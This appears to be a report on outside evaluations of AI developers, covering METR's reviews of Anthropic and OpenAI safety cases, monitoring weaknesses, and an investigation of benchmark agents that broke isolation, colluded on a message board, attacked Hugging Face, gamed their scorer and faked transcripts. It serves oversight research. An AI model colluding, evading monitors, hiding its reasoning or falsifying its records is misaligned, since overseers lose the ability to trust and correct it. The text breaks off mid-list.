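According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team read Anthropic's unredacted report, a draft review of it by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from the alignment tests described in the Claude 4 system card. The team also saw the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below its fourth-level threshold for autonomy. It could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel and ask Apollo Research what Apollo had observed when testing an early version of the model.

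METR also sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions on which its conclusions depended, and asked whether each was true and why. One was that Anthropic had not quietly trained away an ability that its safety thresholds cover. Another was that the model had no known abilities that METR could not reach with its access. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It then sought private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, to see whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. The method is good, but one interview is a weak check on ten assumptions. Anthropic's answers remain private.

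The most useful discovery came when METR asked for details about Anthropic's answer that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If a model loses reward whenever it writes down a bad intention, it may learn to keep the intention and stop writing it down. Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning was therefore weaker than the company had thought. A company can be wrong about its own training in good faith, and the mistake will stay in its safety case until someone asks for the evidence.

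METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might have learned misaligned habits that it could follow without reasoning about them in writing and that Anthropic's tests might not expose, though METR considered this unlikely. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, which depends on the company's precautions.

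A stated goal raises three questions: whether the company ran the test, whether it ran it well, and whether it acted on the result. METR's review mainly answered the second. The sample data showed that Anthropic had run at least some of the tests it cited, but METR could not verify other figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR also saw the evidence behind the decision on autonomy, but its review assesses Anthropic's argument and doesn't examine how staff reached that decision.

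### Opus 4.6 and the answers to two dozen questions

In its next sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again called the risk very low but not negligible. It sent METR an unredacted draft on 11 February 2026, along with another internal review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then answered more than two dozen questions about the report.

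Some of the answers contained facts that were not in the public report. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the training tasks. Staff had checked that these tasks looked no more worrying than the rest, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without being noticed. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but METR also thought undiscovered errors in the report's other experiments were slightly more likely.

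Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR reviewed it again. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the earlier one, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what Anthropic fixed. In the second, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main possible source of dangerous goals, although METR thought such goals could also arise at other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, so its claim that Opus 4.6 lacked them was hard to test.

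METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was uncertain about the supporting claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of those tests as artificial. It had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice its predecessor's rate, although METR says the comparison isn't rigorous.

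METR says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but it doesn't make Anthropic's tests any better. Because the model was already public, METR also reviewed Anthropic's case too late to affect the decision to release it.

The review mostly assessed whether Anthropic had tested the model well, rather than whether it had carried out the work it described. METR learned about the missing 4% because Anthropic told it. Later reviewers can check whether Anthropic followed METR's recommendations. METR advised Anthropic to monitor close to 100% of Claude Code activity, up from 10%, and to have people try to defeat its monitoring and its scans of training tasks. A month later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, described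 an exercise in which people tried to defeat its monitoring. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that the exercise had covered only one key component of a monitoring system. The timing alone doesn't show that METR's advice prompted the exercise.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which claimed that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out dangerous abilities, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

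The risk report stated that none of the 16 believed it could. But three had initially answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. For its review, METR received the survey questions, summaries of these conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up.

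The records did not fully support Anthropic's statement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five people never directly gave a negative answer. Anthropic thought this person was "clearly answering something different" and counted them with the others. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR's March review had accepted that all five changed their answers, which shows that outside reviewers can repeat a company's mistake until they see the underlying records.

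The survey would have been weak evidence even with a correct count. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so 16 people who each thought there was a 45% chance would have produced the same result as 16 who thought there was none. Employees read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged low answers. Anthropic had also followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but had seen only summaries. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no without prompting, as many as 17% of its staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

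METR also objected to the reasoning based on the survey. A model that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction would not have replaced the researchers, but it could still greatly speed up AI development and create the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field during months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. METR again published two versions of its review, and in the later one it dropped its objection to the miscount because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

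This review went furthest in checking whether Anthropic had done what it said. METR confirmed that the survey took place, found an error in the published result, and concluded that the survey could not support the claim. The error was small, a single missing answer, but an outsider could have found it only through nonpublic information. METR also accepted that the model posed little risk of this kind, but not that Anthropic had demonstrated it.

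### The August 2026 report

In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October and the automated research section in November.

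Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, which METR's reviews of the February report did not cover. A reviewer who had read only Anthropic's argument might have missed the gap too, because the people who wrote it believed the filters were working. To find the gap, an evaluator would have needed to compare the filters' logs with a separate record of the traffic they were supposed to cover.

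Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in governing the company, can request an outside review of the report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so and thinks it should next time. A reviewer appointed by the trust would not owe the job to the managers whose claims were under review.

### Reviewing a test before the company finishes it

METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025, while OpenAI could still change them. OpenAI wanted to know whether someone who downloaded the model could train it to be dangerous enough to reach the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity. METR (2025) received a draft paper on the method, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial on an older model, o4-mini. METR and the other reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers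 to clarify details.

OpenAI wanted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, could be carried out within 14 business days, and would improve the tests or the effort to draw out dangerous abilities. METR did not review whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations. In its model card, OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, while METR counts eight as adopted and one as partly addressed.

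| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing risks | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR considered six of these recommendations especially urgent, and OpenAI implemented five. It reran a biology test called ProtocolQA after correcting errors that had inflated earlier scores. That test was important because OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on its three other biology tests. OpenAI also trained the model on material more like ProtocolQA, and showed how performance on one test changed as the model used more computing power. It specified the resources it assumed an attacker would have, and published results that helped distinguish a model's refusals from its inability to answer.

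The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgment. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the thresholds before it saw the results, which a fingerprint published before the tests would have shown.

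METR's advice improved the tests, and METR could confirm most of the changes from the published paper. This is good evidence on whether OpenAI tested the model well, and some evidence that it ran the tests it described. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the results affected the release, because that would require knowing what score would have stopped the release.

### METR's own case at four companies

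METR chose its own question for the *Frontier Risk Report*. It asked whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, and how well such a group could withstand attempts to find and stop it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its internal models, details of how it used and monitored them, and private information on what they could do and how quickly AI development was advancing. METR combined this with its own tests, public research and the results of its earlier attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitoring. It wrote a private report for each company, asked which nonpublic facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

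METR grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of the findings, says METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their users, or both. On METR's hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating. Google reported that its staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code". Agents at the companies often had similar permissions to human employees, and METR knew of no company with strict rules on human oversight of what agents did.

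METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* leaves out "plausibly" and says models now have all three at each of the four companies. METR's wording is better supported, because agents that cheat on difficult tests would not necessarily try to escape human control.

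METR chose its own question, so it could examine a danger without a company having to raise it, and could compare evidence from all four companies. But it still relied on what the companies told it about their monitoring. A company could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did so.

The report is much less useful for checking a stated goal. METR started from a danger rather than from the companies' promises, so the report does not establish whether any particular company ran the tests it had said it would run. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers learn that monitoring across the group had weaknesses, which is relevant to how well the companies protect themselves, but they would struggle to use this to check one company's claim. METR tentatively plans to repeat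 the assessment in late 2026. If the new report covers the same weaknesses, readers could learn whether the companies acted on the findings.

### The Hugging Face logs

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in began with logs of an incident that had already happened. OpenAI had been running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of them started communicating.

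The investigators received two main sets of records. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and supplied a larger, overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators used the board to check whether this set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the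 relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. But OpenAI had extracted both sets of transcripts, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

The AI agents that did most of the analysis ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 in free credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and one failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying about its findings, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

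Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible, and the benchmark's creators estimate that the task is impossible for 30 to 40% of its target programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to trick the automated scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 that had already been active on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined quickly.

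Agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. At least 96 transcripts contain faked entries. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler fakes, which matters to anyone who uses transcripts to check a developer's claims. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, and OpenAI attested that it had not.

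These records are strong evidence on how well OpenAI ran the test. They show that agents that were supposed to be isolated were not, and that many of their tasks were broken. They reveal very little about whether OpenAI acted on earlier warnings. OpenAI has said publicly that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. The best evidence of how it responded would be what staff knew about those boards and what they did about them before July, but OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude earlier incidents in training. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's separate report before it came out, and they did not check its claims.

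### What a full investigation would need

On 28 July, the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder describes two groups of questions, one about what the agents did and the other about why. Comparing these questions with the August findings shows how much the investigators could learn in six days under the agreed terms.

| Question in METR's proposal | What the August investigation found |
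|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, all or nearly all of them assigned ExploitGym tasks |
| Which safeguards were active? | OpenAI had deliberately switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking for the test; how well its safeguards worked was out of scope |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | A preliminary account, based on raw chains of thought |
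| Did agents try to deceive people? | Where agents explained why they wanted to falsify transcripts, their target was the automated scorer |
| Did copies of the model collude? | Yes, on a large scale |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| Did particular training runs cause the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Would the company's planned fixes address the cause? | Out of scope |

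OpenAI also asked to include a question about whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair and the answer was useful, but it directed attention to the benchmark, while the agreement still did not cover the questions about OpenAI's training.

To find out whether the agents would have done something worse, investigators would have to run the main model again under changed conditions. OpenAI had shut that model down and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. A company has good safety reasons to lock away a model that has just taken part in an attack, but it could still keep a secure copy on which investigators could run approved experiments.

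To trace the behaviour to its cause, an investigator could search the training records for when agents began using message boards and check whether they earned more reward afterwards. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators could not pursue this, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from their report to protect its intellectual property.

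METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Doing the narrower one first is sensible, provided the company agrees to the full investigation at the start and preserves the records and the model for it. But METR's proposal is about how agents behave. To learn what OpenAI's managers knew in May, an investigator would also need staff messages, incident reports and the freedom to interview the people who received them.

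## Deciding what evaluators may publish

Developers make their safety promises to the public, so an evaluator who finds a broken promise has little effect if it can tell only the developer. Suppose an evaluator finds that the invented company's staff spent two weeks using a model that had sabotaged 1.4% of its test runs. If the evaluator may tell only the managers who allowed this, everyone else will still believe that the company holds such models back. OpenAI accepts the general point, saying in its November announcement, quoted by ITPro, that public reporting from independent assessments gives people a clearer view of how companies manage risks.

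Private reports still help get problems fixed. After the summer exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company 61 pages of findings. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another might have let agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, act with their users' full permissions. Publishing the details before OpenAI had patched the flaws would have given attackers instructions. Companies also have good reason to remove customers' conversations and real trade secrets from a report, but the people who decide what is too sensitive usually work for the company being evaluated.

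A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute asked developers which publication terms they had given evaluators. The options ranged from letting evaluators publish without approval once the model was released to having the company review the report and publish it itself. Another option was a promise by the company to print an independently written report, unredacted, in its own model card. A company that promises this before testing starts can't back out after seeing the results without breaking its word.

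### When the company approves the whole text

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says in a footnote that it and OpenAI informally understood the review to cover confidential material, not conclusions about risk. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it may freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

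OpenAI kept to the informal understanding, but it had little reason to break it because METR's conclusions were fairly reassuring. If a company blocks a damaging post entirely, readers also don't see any warning in the post's footnotes.

Evaluators can reduce the doubt by listing what was redacted. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR did this in an online discussion. The redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He added that none of them affected METR's conclusions. A list like this reveals no secrets, and a company that objects to one should have to explain why.

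Evaluators in the first of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, also need approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' publications while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. Anthropic could correct newcomers' mistakes by commenting on drafts, without the power to block publication. It will have read SecureBio's current review before deciding whether to give SecureBio more freedom, so an evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by stating in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier.

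### Redactions that readers may never hear about

For the summer exercise, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. The Straits Times reported that the two nonprofits could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed something important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

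The terms for the Hugging Face investigation were better. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and main terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. The two sides then tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. If they failed on something important, METR could still warn readers in a statement at the top of the report. The published statement says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR could not honestly have printed that if OpenAI had removed a crucial fact and refused to let anyone mention the removal. METR put a similar statement, covering all four companies, in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

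Readers have to trust METR's judgment of what is important, but they can see where some of the agents' own words were withheld. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. These paraphrases are partly interpretation, and readers can't check them against the original text. In some cases, the investigators weren't sure what part of the original meant.

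### Redactions the evaluator can dispute

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without a veto from the company. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists categories that cover the same material Anthropic already withholds from METR. If that list is complete, redactions should be rare. When Anthropic does require one, METR can describe the kind of material removed and say publicly whether it agrees with the redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the material.

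Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in the largest banks. Bank inspectors keep most of their findings confidential, but their agency can order a bank to change. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so it depends far more on being able to publish.

Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI leave more room for redaction. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and whether subversive reasoning is detectable. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

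Apollo could therefore report that a model had attempted subversion during internal use but have to leave out the transcript behind that finding. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the same limit. Readers would learn the conclusion and know that evidence was missing, which is enough to start asking OpenAI questions. But they could not check whether Apollo had read the transcript correctly, and OpenAI could dispute the finding while keeping the evidence private.

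Transluce faces a broader restriction, which bars it from sharing results about internal-only models with the public. Under the same restriction, an evaluator who found that the invented company had broken its promise about internal use might be unable to publish anything about the breach.

### What happens when an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish that information independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the information is true.

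Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in May. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, report it as its own finding, subject to redaction. If Apollo can't find the records, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off, and publish the fact if OpenAI agrees. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

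The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since the employee might have misremembered the month or not known that a second monitor was running. An attestation is also more useful to readers than an anonymous remark, because the company has put its name to it and would be embarrassed if a later investigation showed it to be false.

But the rule lets the company decide whether to confirm something that may embarrass it, and a refusal is hard to interpret. OpenAI may refuse because the employee's account is false, because it is true but confidential, or because OpenAI doesn't know whether it is true. OpenAI could be required to say which of these applies. Apollo would also need to say what the unconfirmed statement was about, writing "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring in May" rather than "OpenAI declined one attestation", so that readers know what to ask about.

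Asking for an attestation can also expose the employee who mentioned the monitor. OpenAI approves Apollo's interviewees, so it may be able to guess who it was. Apollo would do better to search the records first and ask for an attestation only if it finds nothing.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters anonymously. By 8 October, one person said, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on. A week later, Anthropic announced that it had no veto over METR's findings.

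The parties were discussing ways to stop evaluators from taking trade secrets to rivals, such as having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that Anthropic kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

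Both replies leave room for the companies to control much of what evaluators publish. Anthropic confirmed that it can block reports by new evaluators. OpenAI's description of its standard practice doesn't match the summer exercise, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Reuters also saw a contract under which a company could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent. If "confidential information" means everything the evaluator learns inside the company, such a clause gives the company almost as much control as a right to approve the whole text. The definition therefore deserves as much attention in a negotiation as the promise of editorial independence.

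METR made its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking developers to allow timely publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported. Evaluators and developers should define "timely" as a specific number of days. The summer exercise at OpenAI ended on 11 August, and the public summary appeared ten weeks later, on 22 October. Some of that delay may have been necessary to fix the flaws. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and an evaluator could agree on a similar limit before starting work. A finding that staff used a model too early requires no repair, so the evaluator should be able to publish it much sooner.

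Evaluators may have their own reasons to hold back, even under generous publication terms. In the Hugging Face report, METR says it knew that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. After feedback from OpenAI, the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell what the report would have emphasised if the investigators hadn't been concerned about future access. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter by evaluators asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Those protections would reduce the pressure, although an evaluator might still worry about getting access after the next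 incident.

### Judging a redaction

METR has used four criteria to assess the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage reports:

- Scope: what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the company's public reason.
- Balance: whether the redaction strikes a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
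- Materiality: whether the missing material bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic removed five passages from its report on Claude Opus 4.6, marking each with a footnote, and gave METR the full text. It labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection". METR accepted the labels overall but found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive.

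That redaction covered only a marked passage, so readers knew that something was missing. The justification was less satisfactory, because the passage was labeled as intellectual property but contained none. METR still supported the redaction, as it did the other four, because disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR says the redacted information as a whole did not greatly affect its conclusions.

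Anthropic was probably entitled to remove the passage, but the loose label matters because almost any bad safety result is commercially sensitive. A company that can use "intellectual property" to mean "commercially sensitive" could remove the findings readers most need. METR also wanted a more exact label for the fifth redaction and suggested adding "operational security" to Anthropic's "public safety reasons". Outsiders who had only the footnotes could not have spotted either problem.

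The criteria apply only to passages that a company writes and then removes. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed in private correspondence, such as the failure of its automated scan on 4% of training tasks. A company can therefore avoid this review by leaving an awkward fact out of its report from the start. An evaluator can close this gap by naming any important fact that the report omits, if the terms allow it.

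### Whether evaluators can keep secrets

METR has elaborate rules against leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's output. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, and telling someone that METR does not have access to a model, which helps them work out which models it can access. Staff also may not use nonpublic information as a basis for commenting on AI companies, so the public does not learn some of what METR knows.

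The rules did not prevent two security incidents, which METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal server. A fault in an app the researcher had built with AI silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got an agent's access key by asking the agent for it, then used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own evaluations use so much computing that heavy use looked normal.

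In May attackers tried to get into METR's systems, possibly to gain access to advanced models. As far as METR can tell, they got none of its sensitive data. But they probed a public tool with a bug that exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model output that METR had put in the database by accident. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never discovered it. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public tools from its internal systems.

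Companies have reason to be cautious, since the attackers might have exposed a developer's private data if they had been luckier. But neither incident involved an evaluator taking secrets to a rival, the fear Reuters reported, and approving METR's reports would not have prevented either one. Keeping sensitive records on the company's own machines, as OpenAI did in the summer exercise, would help more.

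METR showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes at their request. METR disclosed this in the post, which lets readers allow for the companies' influence.

### What a published report should tell its reader

The AEF-1 standard, which METR staff helped write, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations (METR, 2025). Whatever standard an evaluator follows, readers need at least the following information to judge how far to trust a report's conclusions.

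| Subject | What the evaluator should disclose | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Access requested and refused | Each record, system or interview the evaluator asked for, whether the company provided it, and the reason for any refusal | Transluce plans to publish which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined |
| Redactions and their effect | Where each redaction is, the company's reason, whether the evaluator agrees, and which conclusions it weakens | METR assessed all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report |
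| Funding | Payments, free computing, equipment, and any other business with the company | METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 in free credits |
| Who approved the text | Who at the company read it, what they had the power to change, and what changed | METR named OpenAI's communications and legal team in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What the evaluator did not examine | The models, dates and questions left out, and who decided to leave them out | METR listed earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned fixes as outside the Hugging Face investigation |

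## Access and audits required by law

The evaluators described so far could examine a developer's records only because the developer agreed. A law can require a developer to give access to its models and records, or to hire an auditor. It can also penalise a developer for breaking its published safety policy or describing its practices inaccurately.

Suppose the invented company's staff use a model that sabotaged 1.3% of its test runs. A regulator with a right of access could demand the run logs and find the breach. An auditor that the law required the company to hire would have to report it. A prosecutor could ask a court for a fine, but only after someone had found the breach. Penalties therefore have little effect unless a regulator, an auditor or a whistleblower can see the records.

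### The EU's right to examine a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a right of access. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, document the tests and report serious incidents.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complied. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses, or that sends misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever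 is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

With them, the Commission could check much of a promise like the invented company's, because dated runs, evaluation code and discarded results are information about how a developer tested its model. Oversight is weakest for internal use, because the Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet the invented company promised to test models before its own staff used them. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face also ran on an internal research model.

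Outside evaluators can't invoke either article. The Commission could appoint METR's staff as experts, but they would then be answering the Commission's questions.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show the Commission that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory that ignores part of the Code doesn't break the law by that alone. Companies that don't follow the Code must show that they comply some other way. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines.

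Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. They also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues proposed access levels because what counts as adequate is open to argument. The Code is more exact about publication and doesn't let a company's disclosure policy delay an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk.

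The Commission gets more of the test record than these evaluators do. Signatories send its AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model sabotaged 4 of 300 runs, five random transcripts would have about a 6.5% chance of including at least one of the four. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need them to check a count like this.

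### Researchers approved by a regulator

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a route to private data that does not depend on the company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers an AI developer only if the Commission designates one of the developer's services. The procedure has six steps:

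1. A researcher applies to the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the platform has its EU base. For many large platforms this is Ireland. The researcher can also apply through the regulator at home, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding and can keep the data secure. The project must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
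3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way of meeting the request.
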